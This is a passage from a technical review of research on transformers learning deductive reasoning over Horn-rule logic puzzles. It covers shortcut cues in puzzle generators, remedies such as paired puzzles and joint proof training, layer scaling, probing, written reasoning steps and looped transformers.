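The basic model is a small version of Meta's Llama 3 design, with eight layers, four attention heads per layer and about 2.2 million parameters. Most of the experiments leave out the feed-forward blocks. The model reads symbols instead of English sentences, and each token's vector includes a learned label for its role, such as fact, premise, conclusion or query. BERT had to infer these roles from the text, so reducing the shortcuts isn't the only reason the two models' results differ.

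All the training puzzles come from Rule-Priority, the generator that draws facts and rules at random. They have up to 30 propositions, one to three premises per rule and a proof depth of up to 6. There are 50,000 puzzles for each combination of depth and answer, or 700,000 in total. The tests change the generator (to Label-Priority or its variant LP*), the number of propositions (up to 60) and the depth (7 to 12).

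Training worked only when weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, also applied to the parameters that rescale the vectors before each block. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near 50% in every configuration, even for models that wrote out their steps.

### How depth gave away the answer

In randomly generated puzzles, the number of queries falls exponentially with proof depth, so researchers have to select puzzles to get enough deep ones. Selecting unprovable ones by backward depth, as Zhang and colleagues did, creates a shortcut that Vompa and Tammet found in Rule-Priority puzzles. Here is an example:

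- Fact: a
- Rules: a→b, f→g, g→h, h→i
- Query: i

Backward chaining goes from i to h, g and f before it fails, so the puzzle counts as depth 3. Forward chaining derives b in one round and then stops. Proving a query of depth 3 always takes at least three rounds of forward chaining. A model could therefore answer "false" whenever derivations stop early, without checking the query.

The first remedy is to count depth in rounds of forward derivation for unprovable queries too. In an unprovable puzzle of depth 3, the rules must then yield new facts for three rounds without deriving the query.

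This weakens the cue but doesn't remove it. For a provable query, the count stops when forward chaining reaches the query, although other derivations may continue. Only provable training puzzles can run for more than six rounds, so an unusually long run of derivations still points to "true".

### Pairs of puzzles with opposite answers

The second remedy deals with cues such as the number of rules. For each training puzzle, Vompa and Tammet make another that looks nearly the same but has the opposite answer.

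In the example from the background, the facts are a and d, the rules are a→b, b∧d→c, c→e and f→e, and the query is e. Replacing c→e with b∧f→e makes e unprovable, because both rules that conclude e then require f, which can't be proved. The puzzle still has four rules, two of which conclude e, and b and c still follow from the facts.

The program that does this for Rule-Priority puzzles removes rules or facts one at a time until the query is no longer provable. At each step it chooses the removal that leaves the longest run of derivations. It usually replaces a removed rule with one that has the same conclusion but whose premises don't complete the proof. To make an unprovable query provable, it adds a rule that completes a proof of the required depth and removes another rule with the same conclusion.

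The edited puzzles have roughly the reverse of the original correlations. If a provable puzzle has many rules, its partner also has many rules but the answer "false". Combining the two sets therefore cancels much of the correlation between each feature and the answer "true", as these figures for Rule-Priority show:

| Feature | Original puzzles | Edited puzzles | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
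| Number of facts | 0.123 | −0.070 | 0.030 |
| Times the query appears | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 |

The number of rules whose conclusion is the query was the strongest cue in the table, and it remains the strongest after the edits. The ratio of rules to facts hardly changes.

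A short argument shows why close pairs make simple shortcuts costly. Let $\phi(x)$ be a list of a puzzle's surface statistics, and suppose a model judges puzzles by a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(x)$. If the statistics of two paired puzzles differ by $\Delta\phi$, separating their scores by a margin $\epsilon$ requires

$$\lVert w \rVert \ge \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert \Delta\phi \rVert}.$$

The more alike the two puzzles are, the larger the weights must be, and weight decay penalises large weights. But the argument covers only weighted sums. Vompa and Tammet point out that a transformer could learn to recognise which puzzles have been edited and apply the original statistics to the rest.

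The pairs double the training data, which might improve accuracy by itself. To check this, the researchers halved the original set before adding partners. Models trained on this set scored 85.1% on Label-Priority puzzles up to depth 6, compared with 76.9% for models trained on the same number of unpaired puzzles. Doubling the paired set gave 85.2%. The improvement therefore seems to come from the pairing. However, with only three training runs of each kind, the 8.2-point difference varied too much between runs (±6.4) to be statistically significant.

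### Why one-way attention makes rule order matter

With causal attention, the vectors at a rule cannot depend on later text. Suppose a puzzle has the fact a and the query c. If a→b comes before b→c, the model can record at b→c that c holds. If b→c comes first, the model must combine the rules at a later position, however many layers it has.

The generators shuffle the rules, so the model has to handle both orders. A random shuffle puts a chain of six rules in proof order only once in 720 times on average.

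The third remedy is two-way attention within the puzzle, which allows the same computation with either order. It also raises accuracy on Label-Priority by 6.0 points on average for models that write out their proofs. These models err by deriving propositions that don't follow or by missing some that do. Two-way attention reduces both errors, but unsupported derivations remain more common than omissions until the paired puzzles are added to training.

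### Learning to answer directly from written proofs

The last remedy trains the same model to answer directly and to write out proofs. Each training sequence contains the puzzle, a direct verdict and a forward-chaining proof. Both outputs can attend to the puzzle, but an attention mask stops them from attending to each other, so the model cannot copy one from the other.

The written proof can influence direct answers only through training. Writing a proof and answering directly use the same weights and the same vectors for the puzzle, and both require the model to find rules whose premises are known. Vompa and Tammet suggest that learning this from proofs gives the model operations it can reuse across its layers when it answers directly. Training on separate copies of the puzzle, one with the verdict and one with the proof, gave almost the same accuracy on Label-Priority as putting both in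 one sequence (85.3% versus 85.7%), while training on verdicts alone gave 65.6%.

In Maltoni and Ferrara's experiments, written steps provided both more feedback during training and a place to store intermediate results, so it was unclear how much each helped. Here the model has no written steps to read when it answers directly, so the whole improvement must come from what it learned in training.

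The benefit of training with proofs depends on having enough layers. It raised the accuracy of four-layer models on Label-Priority from 56.0% to 71.1% at depth 2, but only from 53.9% to 57.2% at depth 6. Two-layer models gained less than two points at either depth.

### What each remedy contributes

To separate these effects, Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer models with every combination of joint training, two-way attention, paired puzzles and feed-forward blocks. The table gives the average percentage-point change in the accuracy of direct answers for puzzles with up to 30 propositions and a depth of up to 6.

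| Added component | Label-Priority | Rule-Priority (used in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training on proofs | 18.9 ± 8.4 | 19.6 ± 16.8 |
| Two-way attention | 8.4 ± 7.1 | 7.7 ± 8.7 |
| Paired puzzles, with joint training | 7.1 ± 3.0 | −0.5 ± 1.2 |
| Paired puzzles, without joint training | −0.6 ± 7.8 | −27.5 ± 14.6 |
| Feed-forward blocks | −2.4 ± 5.7 | −4.3 ± 10.4 |

The ranges are standard deviations across combinations, so they mainly show how much each component's effect depends on the others. On Label-Priority, the first three gains are statistically significant, while the last two changes are not.

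In the paper's full results, two-way attention adds about 14 points on average with joint training but only about 3 without it. Attending to all the rules seems to help little unless training also teaches the model how to use them.

A model with none of the remedies scored 87.9% on Rule-Priority but 56.8% on Label-Priority, so most of what it had learned didn't transfer. Adding only the paired puzzles cut its Rule-Priority accuracy to 55.7%. Without joint training, the paired puzzles brought three of the four combinations close to chance, and the exception had two-way attention and no feed-forward blocks. Vompa and Tammet suggest that these models had relied on the cues to reduce their errors, and that removing the cues left them with too little to learn from. That would explain why a dataset with fewer shortcuts can produce a worse model.

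With all three remedies and no feed-forward blocks, the eight-layer model reached 85.7% accuracy on Label-Priority. The same model without the remedies scored 56.8%. That is a fairer comparison than one with BERT, which averages about 88% over depths 0 to 6 on data from the same generator. BERT has 12 layers and much wider vectors, and Zhang and colleagues counted the depth of its unprovable test queries backward, which can leave little to derive from the facts.

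Reinforcement learning added little to supervised training. Vompa and Tammet trained their best proof-writing models further with GRPO, a method that favours outputs with above-average rewards, but this did not meaningfully improve accuracy on the other generators. Another method, FlowRL, made the models miss more derivations as puzzles got deeper.

### One layer applied eight times

Forward chaining repeats the same operation in every round, but an ordinary transformer has to learn it separately in each layer. Vompa and Tammet therefore also trained a weight-tied model, called a Universal Transformer, which passes the vectors through a single layer eight times. The hand-built BERT similarly uses the same weights in every layer after the first.

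The table gives percentage accuracy on Label-Priority puzzles with up to 30 propositions and a depth of up to 6, averaged over three runs. All four models used the three remedies.

| Model | Without feed-forward blocks | With feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Eight different layers | 85.2 ± 0.7 | 89.1 ± 2.2 |
| One layer, eight times | 85.9 ± 3.6 | 95.9 ± 1.5 |

Repeating the layer helps significantly only if it has a feed-forward block. In the hand-built network, this block checks whether all the premises of a rule are known. This check would be useful in every round, and with shared weights the model has to learn it only once. However, nobody has examined whether the trained block does this.

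The gain is also limited to the training depths. On puzzles of depth 7 to 12, both models with feed-forward blocks scored 63.4%.

### From 8 to 128 layers

Vompa and Tammet then increased the number of layers, keeping the three remedies and leaving out the feed-forward blocks. Training the eight-layer model took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and the 128-layer model took about two weeks. These are the results on Label-Priority, in percent:

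| Layers | Depth 0–6, up to 30 propositions: direct | Written proof | Depth 0–6, up to 60 propositions: direct | Written proof | Depth 7–12, up to 30 propositions: direct | Written proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 80.9 | 88.2 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 95.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
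| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

Up to depth 6, the gap between direct answers and written proofs disappears, both on puzzles from a generator the models were not trained on and on puzzles with up to twice as many propositions as in training. On the larger puzzles, the deeper models do slightly better when they answer directly, possibly because more propositions can make a written proof longer and give the model more chances to make a mistake.

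The researchers consider the gap closed when direct answers come within one percentage point of written proofs at every depth and stay there in all larger models. For puzzles with up to 30 propositions, closing the gap took 16 layers on Rule-Priority, 24 on LP* and 48 on Label-Priority. With up to 60 propositions, it took at most 64 layers.

Beyond depth 6, the gap closed in only one of the six combinations of generator and puzzle size, which was Rule-Priority with up to 60 propositions, at 128 layers. Direct answers still improved greatly, but unevenly. On Label-Priority with up to 30 propositions, the 96-layer model scored 77.8%, less than the 64-layer model, while the 128-layer model scored 93.2%. These appear to be single training runs, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

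Neither widening the model nor training it longer matched the effect of adding layers. A wider eight-layer model with 16 heads per layer has roughly as many parameters as the 128-layer model, but it scored only 90.6% on Label-Priority up to depth 6. Training the basic model four times as long brought it to 87.2%. Adding layers didn't help without joint training. Models trained only on verdicts scored 65.6% with eight layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32.

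In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin (2025) found that models which answer directly generalise only if their training problems follow a fixed pattern. The shuffled Horn rules have no such pattern, so joint training and more layers seem to overcome that limitation, at least on problems of the depths seen in training.

Ordinary language models did not show the same ability. Vompa and Tammet gave Label-Priority puzzles to open models with about 30 billion parameters, including Qwen 3 from 2025. The models' accuracy fell to about 50% from depth 2 onward when they had to answer directly, but Qwen 3 stayed above 90% when it wrote out its steps.

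### Why so many layers?

The hand-built network needs eight layers for depth 6, but the trained models needed between 8 and 64 to match written proofs. Vompa and Tammet describe the number of layers they needed as essentially exponential. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, by Yao, Du and colleagues, found that when models answer directly, the number of layers needed grows linearly with the number of steps, though the amount of training data grows exponentially. The two results don't necessarily conflict. All the models in the scaling experiment trained on the same depths, so the experiment shows how accuracy changes with the number of layers, but not how the number of layers must grow as training proofs get longer.

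The strict standard also accounts for part of the difference. Sixteen layers are enough for 96.6% accuracy on Label-Priority, and most of the layers beyond that only remove the last few errors.

Another part may come from having to learn the same operation many times. The weight-tied model with a feed-forward block scored 95.9% after eight passes, almost as much as the model with 16 separate layers. A trained network may also need several layers for one deduction. If a vector stores many propositions in overlapping directions, reading one of them picks up interference from the others. Vompa and Tammet suggest that additional layers can gradually reduce this interference.

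### Traces of provability in the puzzle text

If a model does forward chaining, it has to keep a record of what it has derived. Vompa and Tammet looked for this record at every token of the puzzle, not just where the model gives its answer.

They could not simply apply the model's output layer to earlier layers, as the logit lens does, because each layer may rotate the vectors. The same information would then point in a different direction. They therefore collected the vectors from layer $\ell$ in a matrix $H^{(\ell)}$ and looked for the rotation or reflection $R^{(\ell)}$ that best aligns them with the vectors in the final layer $L$:

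$$R^{(\ell)} = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \left\lVert H^{(\ell)} R - H^{(L)} \right\rVert_F .$$

This is known as Procrustes alignment. After aligning the vectors, they read each token with the model's own output weights for "provable" and "unprovable" and compared the results with a logic solver's.

On puzzles up to depth 6, the readings became more accurate as models got deeper. In the larger models, tokens throughout the puzzle increasingly show whether their propositions are provable, including those that are only intermediate steps. The loss covered only the output, so the models were not trained to give a verdict at these positions. The readings are therefore fairly good evidence that the models work out much more than whether the query holds.

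The alignment step also avoids the worst of the representation dilemma described in the previous section, because it is restricted to a rotation. A rotation preserves all distances and angles between vectors, so it cannot carry out a deduction that the network has not done. But like any probe, the alignment step does not show whether later layers use the information.

### Forward chaining, joined rules or both

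The record of intermediate steps is better evidence for forward chaining than for joining rules, because a model that joins a→b and b→c to get a→c can derive c from a without ever marking b as provable. However, other evidence in the paper's appendix suggests that the models also join rules when this is easy.

Vompa and Tammet applied the aligned probe to the query token of an eight-layer model and recorded the layer at which its reading settled on the correct answer. For puzzles whose rules all have one premise, at least three quarters of the readings had settled by about layer $\lceil \log_2 \delta \rceil$, where $\delta$ is the proof depth, as one would expect if the model joins rules in pairs. When all the rules had three premises, the readings settled only around layer $\delta$, as one would expect from forward chaining. For a proof of depth 6, this means about layer 3 with one-premise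 rules and about layer 6 with three-premise rules.

The number of premises also affects how well shallow models do. The next table gives accuracy on Rule-Priority puzzles of depth 5, in percent, for models with 256-entry vectors:

| Layers | One premise per rule | Two premises | Three premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 92 | 80 | 65 |
| 8 | 98 | 97 | 90 |

If each layer does one round of forward chaining, a four-layer model cannot do five rounds, but it has enough layers to join rules. Such a model should do well on single-premise rules and poorly on three-premise rules, and the results match this. Joined rules can contain many premises, which a head must read from the vectors at the same time, so wider vectors should help most when the model relies on joining. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 raised the four-layer model's accuracy on three-premise rules from 65% to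 72%, but the eight-layer model's only from 90% to 91%.

The two-layer model answers 84% of the single-premise puzzles correctly. Two layers shouldn't be enough for either method, because even joining takes three rounds to cover a chain of five rules. The model probably gets many of these answers from statistical cues. Such cues could also make the probe's reading settle early in the eight-layer model, so early settling on single-premise puzzles is not specific evidence for joining.

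The same difficulty arises with the weight-tied model, whose reading settled before the sixth pass on Rule-Priority puzzles of depth 6 but took at least six passes on Label-Priority puzzles. The weights were identical, so the model seems to reach its answer differently depending on the puzzle. Vompa and Tammet treat the early settling as a sign that repeating a layer doesn't prevent shortcuts, and the later settling as support for forward chaining.

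They conclude that a model need not learn a single algorithm, and that the truth may lie between forward chaining and joining. A mixture could explain why intermediate propositions become provable even when the model saves layers. Take the facts a and d and the rules a→b, b→c, c→e and e∧d→g, with the query g. Forward chaining needs four rounds. A mixed method needs three:

1. Derive b from a. At the same time, join b→c and c→e to get b→e.
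2. Derive c and e from b.
3. Derive g from e and d.

The model would have marked b, c and e as provable, as in forward chaining, but reached g one round sooner.

No causal test has settled which account is right. Vompa and Tammet argue that more powerful, non-linear methods would run into the representation dilemma, but a simple patching experiment needs no complicated mapping. In the example, one could overwrite the vectors at every occurrence of b with vectors from a puzzle in which b is unprovable, and see whether the model still derives c. It should fail if it uses forward chaining, but succeed if it has already joined a→b and b→c. If the model mixes the two methods, the result may depend on the layer and on how many premises the surrounding rules have, so averaging over all puzzles could hide both methods.

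## Proofs longer than those in training: written steps and repeated layers

Vompa and Tammet's deeper models were nearly perfect on proofs up to depth 6, the limit in training, but did worse on proofs of depth 7 to 12. Test puzzles can also be larger than those in training or come from another generator, and a model may stay accurate under one kind of change but not another.

A model can do more rounds of inference without extra parameters by writing out its steps or by running the same layers more times. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) treats both as repeated use of the same transformer. Each use adds a token to the text when the model writes out steps, and passes its vectors on to the next use when the layers are repeated. Either way, a longer proof gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

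### How errors build up

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. Of 100 proofs, 99 survive the first step on average, about 98 survive the second and about 97 the third. After 20 steps,

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.818,$$

so only about 82% of the proofs are free of errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general formula. If each step fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$ and the answer requires all $N$ steps, the model succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

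| Reliability of one step | 6 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Small improvements in per-step accuracy near 100% therefore matter a great deal, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error, while one with 99.9% has the same chance of completing about 693. The paper also finds that language models' error rates vary over long tasks and that the models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

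In forward chaining, a model can recover more easily from overlooking a rule than from writing down a proposition that doesn't follow. It can still apply the overlooked rule later, because known propositions stay known, but later steps can build on the unsupported proposition.

Accuracy on verdicts can hide many errors in the proofs, because a wrong proof can still end in the right verdict. If every failed 20-step proof ended in a random "true" or "false", the model would still give the right verdict about 91% of the time.

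### Whole proofs and single steps on SimpleLogic

In *Reasoning in Transformers*, Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) tested written steps on the puzzles BERT had failed on. They used BART, a pretrained model of similar size that can generate text. Their test puzzles differed from the training puzzles only in the generator that produced them. Both sets had the same range of sizes and depths of 0 to 6.

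The two systems compared were WP-BART, which writes a whole proof followed by a verdict, and SIP-BART, which writes one rule at a time. In SIP-BART, a symbolic module, an ordinary program, applies each rule and updates the puzzle. In the example from the background, with the facts a and d, the network would write a→b. The module would add b to the facts and return the new puzzle, and the network would then write b∧d→c. The network and module alternate in this way until the network outputs a verdict.

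The table gives overall accuracy in percent, with BERT retrained for comparison.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, verdict only | WP-BART | SIP-BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |
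| Balanced Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 87.5 | 83.2 | 99.99 |

Generating whole proofs did not remove the shortcuts. WP-BART, trained on Label-Priority, learned to answer "false" when a puzzle looked deep. Its accuracy on Rule-Priority puzzles rose from 65.5% at depth 3 to 76.5% at depth 6, but about 76% of the depth-6 queries were unprovable, and the model recognised only 3% of the provable ones. The same imbalance may explain why Zhang and colleagues' Label-Priority BERT also became more accurate with depth on Rule-Priority puzzles.

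WP-BART trained on Rule-Priority had the opposite problem. It labeled about 43% of the unprovable Label-Priority queries true, compared with 27% after training on the balanced set. Enström and colleagues take the better transfer after balancing as a sign that the model still used the number of rules. But balancing also raised accuracy on ordinary Rule-Priority puzzles from 84.5% to 88.7%, so some of the improvement may come from better learning overall.

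SIP-BART scored at least 99.8% in every combination. Its network only has to find the next applicable rule, and the number of rules has little bearing on which one that is. But the two systems differ in training as well as output length. SIP-BART trained on almost four million separate forward-chaining steps, whereas WP-BART learned backward-chaining proofs. The researchers think the extra training examples probably helped, and that failed proofs for unprovable queries may have been hard for WP-BART to learn. Models that write whole proofs can do much better than WP-BART did, as Vompa and Tammet's models show.

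### What the symbolic module repairs

The module keeps the list of known facts, so nothing the network has derived gets lost. It also checks premises, so if the network suggests f→e while f is unknown, the module leaves the facts unchanged and prompts the network for another rule. Such suggestions occurred in at most 0.02% of proofs. In the examples the researchers examined, the network had treated the conclusion of the last rule in the text as a fact, probably because the facts come right after it.

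The module does not check the final verdict. In a few cases the network answered "true" after proving a synonym of the query, such as "adorable" instead of "cute". In others it answered "false" too early, usually with one applicable rule left. The most common error was writing a rule that wasn't in the puzzle, either by leaving out a premise or by using a synonym, such as "courageous" for "fearless". This happened in up to 0.87% of proofs, though most of those proofs still ended in the right verdict.

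A stricter module could catch invented rules and mistaken queries by comparing the network's output with the puzzle. It would have to check whether any rule still applied to catch a premature "false". A program that can do this can also solve the puzzle without the network, so the network would only choose the order of the steps.

How much the module helps with a 20-step proof depends on the kind of errors the network makes. Suppose the network makes an error at 1% of steps, every error is an inapplicable rule, and a second attempt is just as reliable as the first. Both attempts then fail at only 0.01% of steps, and 99.8% of the proofs succeed. If half of the errors are instead premature verdicts, which the module accepts, only about 90% of the proofs succeed.

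Retrying also works only if the network can give a different answer the second time. If it always chooses its most probable output, it will repeat the same mistake when given the same text. Enström and colleagues suggest generating several candidate rules and having the module select a valid one.

### Learning to search from written examples

3-SAT, which is like 2-SAT but allows up to three literals per clause, requires guessing, unlike Horn puzzles, where every applicable rule is safe to use. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* builds a transformer with seven layers and five heads per layer that solves 3-SAT formulas by writing out a search.

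The model writes down an assignment one literal at a time. For each clause, its attention heads count the literals that the assignment has not made false:

- If the count is zero, the clause has failed. The model goes back and changes an earlier guess, or answers "unsatisfiable" if it has no guesses left.
- If the count is one and the variable has no value yet, that literal must be true. With a and b false, for example, a∨b∨c forces c.
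- If no clause fails or forces a literal, and some clause is still unsatisfied, the model guesses a value for another variable.

The second case is forward chaining in another form, because the clause a∨b∨c can be read as the rule ¬a∧¬b→c. The model checks all the clauses in one pass, so it writes only the results.

For $p$ variables, the search takes at most $p \cdot 2^{p+1}$ written tokens, or about 42 million for 20 variables. On the formulas tested, the model never wrote more than $8p \cdot 2^{0.08p}$ tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables. It solved every test formula with 4 to 20 variables.

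The researchers then trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on the written-out searches of an ordinary solver. Some training sets had formulas with 6 to 10 variables, and others had formulas with 11 to 15. The researchers also used three formula generators, one of which made pairs that differed by a single token but had opposite answers.

When only the generator changed, the models' verdicts were at least 99.1% accurate in every combination. Their searches were fully correct less often, with a low of 86.1% in one combination. Verdicts in that combination were still 99.8% accurate, so many flawed searches ended in the correct answer.

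Accuracy fell sharply when formulas had more variables than those in training. This test changed the size of the formula and usually the length of the search too. The researchers had shuffled the variable names so that the models saw all 20 in training, so unfamiliar names did not cause the drop.

The paper connects this failure to its hand-built model, which needs more parameters for more variables. Softmax always puts a little attention in the wrong places, so fixed weights eventually become too imprecise as formulas grow. But this doesn't fully explain the trained models' failure. A network built for 20 variables also handles 10, so a trained model could have enough capacity for larger formulas and still not have learned to use it. The formulas and searches also extended into text positions that the model had rarely or never used in training.

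### When written proofs help and when they hurt

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, compared written proofs with direct answers on more than 23 million statements of propositional logic. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. The models, with up to 32 billion parameters, are much larger than the others in this section.

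Whether writing a proof helped depended on the kind of statement. Models that wrote proofs, especially the larger ones, generally did better on two broad collections with relatively short proofs, but models that answered directly did better on two narrow collections. The biggest gap was about 50 percentage points, for a model with 7 billion parameters on variants of the pigeonhole principle. The principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two. Its proofs can be exponentially long.

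The written proofs reduced wrong verdicts, but on the deep problems the models often kept writing without reaching a verdict. The proofs also included failed attempts from the search, so their length reflects the search as well as the final proof. Horn puzzles avoid much of this problem because forward chaining stays short and never backtracks.

To study the trade-off in a simpler setting, Tong and colleagues trained a one-layer model to decide whether one symbol led to another in a set of separate chains of implications. They trained it on pairs up to a certain distance apart and then tested it on more distant pairs. Its accuracy on the more distant pairs stayed high when it wrote out its steps, but when it answered directly, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to $1/B^2$ as the number of chains $B$ grew.

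Doubling the model's width doubled the length of chain it could learn with direct answers, but with written steps that length grew only by a factor of about 1.4. Each written chain listed all its symbols, so the few that mattered became harder to pick out as the list grew. The researchers don't claim that this explains why the large models struggled with deep proofs, where the main problem seems to have been failing to stop.

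### Learning to follow chains from rewards alone

The models above learned from complete examples of written reasoning. Ran-Milo and colleagues instead rewarded a one-layer model only for correct final answers. Each of their puzzles contains two chains of equal length, and the model has to find the end of the chain that contains the starting symbol. Starting nearer the end makes the proof shorter without changing the size of the puzzle, so the training puzzles had to include some that started there.

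An untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated symbol. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at the end of either chain, so the reward doesn't depend on its earlier steps. If the model starts far from the end, it almost always jumps before getting there, and the useful training signal becomes exponentially weak. If it starts near the end, it often gets there without jumping, so training reinforces steps in the right direction. The same kind of step works everywhere on the chain, so the model can then use it from starting points farther away than any in training.

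The theorem guarantees that, after enough training, each step goes forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, so errors can still accumulate over a long chain. The upper bound on training time is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so making errors ten times rarer raises the bound by a factor of 100.

The researchers also trained a general-purpose language model with 3 billion parameters on systems of equations, and tested it on problems of difficulty 15:

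| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training only on problems easier than the test worked far better than training only on problems as hard as the test. But training only on very easy problems also failed.

Whether written steps extend to longer problems depends on the task as well as the training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves this for a one-layer model that tracks a changing state. The model generalises to much longer sequences if exactly one operation leads from any given state to any other. It generalises less far for another family of operations, in which several can have the same effect on a state. Training the model repeatedly on its own solutions lets it handle longer sequences.

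### Running the same layers again

If a layer has learned to do one round of forward chaining, each extra pass through it could add another round without new weights. This works only if each pass leaves its results in a form the next pass can use.

Sharing weights across layers does not guarantee that a model can solve proofs longer than those in training. Vompa and Tammet's weight-tied model did well only at the training depths. However, if each pass applies one round of rules, the model's eight passes were too few for a proof of depth 12. The studies below increase the number of passes during testing.

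In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained a small model to evaluate nested Boolean expressions such as !((T&F)|(!(T|F))), where "!" means "not". Training used up to 8 levels of nesting and between 4 and 16 passes. With enough passes, the model was more than 90% accurate at depth 14, which is 1.75 times the maximum training depth, and using up to 24 passes did not reduce accuracy. The training and test expressions came from the same generator and used the same symbols, but deeper expressions are also usually longer.

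This result is only weak evidence for repeated layers, because an ordinary transformer averaged 97% on the deeper expressions and the repeated model averaged 95%, though with less than a sixth as many parameters. The task is also easier than rule chaining in one respect, because the brackets show which values to combine.

Repeated layers made a much bigger difference on a graph task, where the model had to decide whether one node could be reached from another. Attention could move only between neighbouring nodes, so a path of eight links needed at least eight passes. After training on up to five links, the repeated model was perfect at eight, while an ordinary transformer performed at chance. At ten links the repeated model also fell to chance, even with 20 passes. Doubling the width of its vectors raised accuracy at ten links to 84%, so the limit came partly from the model's capacity.

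Chen also tried rewarding the correct final verdict after every pass, which made the model worse. After one pass, it was 65–70% accurate on paths of 12 links. Information could not have travelled that far in one pass, so the model must have been guessing from other features of the graph. It failed on paths of ten links even with enough passes. Intermediate feedback had helped in He and colleagues' parity task and in Muşat's chain task, where the targets included partial results. Chen's model instead had to give the final answer on early passes, before it could have worked it out, which encouraged shortcuts.

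### Too few passes and too many

More passes can eventually make answers worse. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, explain how this happens in a simplified model that decides which nodes of a graph are connected. They trained it with three passes on eight separate paths of four nodes each. It then solved two paths of 16 nodes perfectly with six passes, but failed with fewer or more. Both graphs had 32 nodes, so the test changed how far information had to travel.

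Let $P$ be a matrix that spreads information from each node to its neighbours, and let $E$ be a matrix in which all entries are equal, as if every node were connected to every other. After $t$ passes, the model's output is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - E\right).$$

The power $3^t$ means each pass triples the number of spreading steps. This is more like joining rules than forward chaining one rule at a time. With too few passes, information does not reach the far end of a path.

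The number $\gamma$ causes the opposite problem. Training usually makes it slightly less than 1, because a fixed number of passes leaves some information only partly spread, and shrinking the second term reduces the resulting error. If the factor in front of that term is 0.9 after three passes, it is about 0.72 after four, 0.38 after five and 0.05 after six. As the factor approaches zero, the output approaches $E$, and the model starts to classify separate paths as connected. In a logic puzzle, the equivalent mistake would be classifying unprovable propositions as provable.

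Training with more passes brings $\gamma$ closer to 1 and widens the useful range. The theorem covers a model without softmax or feed-forward blocks on undirected graphs, so it does not give the limits for Horn rules.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in a more realistic transformer. The model memorised facts, such as which entity a relation leads to, and then had to follow a series of relations without writing anything. It was trained on up to 12 steps and could not go much further with the same number of passes as in training. When given more passes after training, a model trained with six reached 14 steps and one trained with eight reached 19. Each pass went through four layers, so it could cover more than one step.

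As the number of passes increased, the model's preference for the correct answer rose to a peak and then declined, which Kohli and colleagues call "overthinking". The peak was lower for longer problems, so a smaller decline was enough to make the answer wrong. Varying the number of passes during training slowed the decline. The researchers also let the model stop when its prediction was stable and its confidence was high, since a prediction can stop changing while confidence is still low.

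Results can also differ greatly between training runs. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), some looped models trained on binary addition could add numbers much longer than those in training, while others failed just beyond the training lengths. One successful run therefore gives little evidence of how reliably training finds such a solution.

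### When intermediate results stop being usable

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines the internals of two kinds of looped model to see what fails. Each task starts with a value and applies operations in the order given, so inputs with more steps are also longer. The training inputs had up to 12 tokens.

One model stored the current result at the answer position and updated it on each pass. On inputs of 30 tokens, it performed only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 correctly. When the researchers replaced the vector at the answer position with the one from a run on just the first 20 tokens, accuracy rose to 83.6%. So the model could still apply the operations, but the stored result had deteriorated.

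The other model passed its result along the input from one operation to the next. After extra passes, the researchers could still read an older result from its vector with 96.9% accuracy, but the model could hardly use it, and a score for the next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a particular direction to the vector raised the score to 0.698 without changing which result the vector represented. So even if a probe can detect that b is marked as provable, the next pass may not be able to use b to derive c.

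Neither model reliably recovered from errors. If $h_k$ is the probability of a first error at step $k$, given that all earlier steps were correct, the chance of completing $K$ steps without an error is

$$S_K = \prod_{k=1}^{K} (1-h_k).$$

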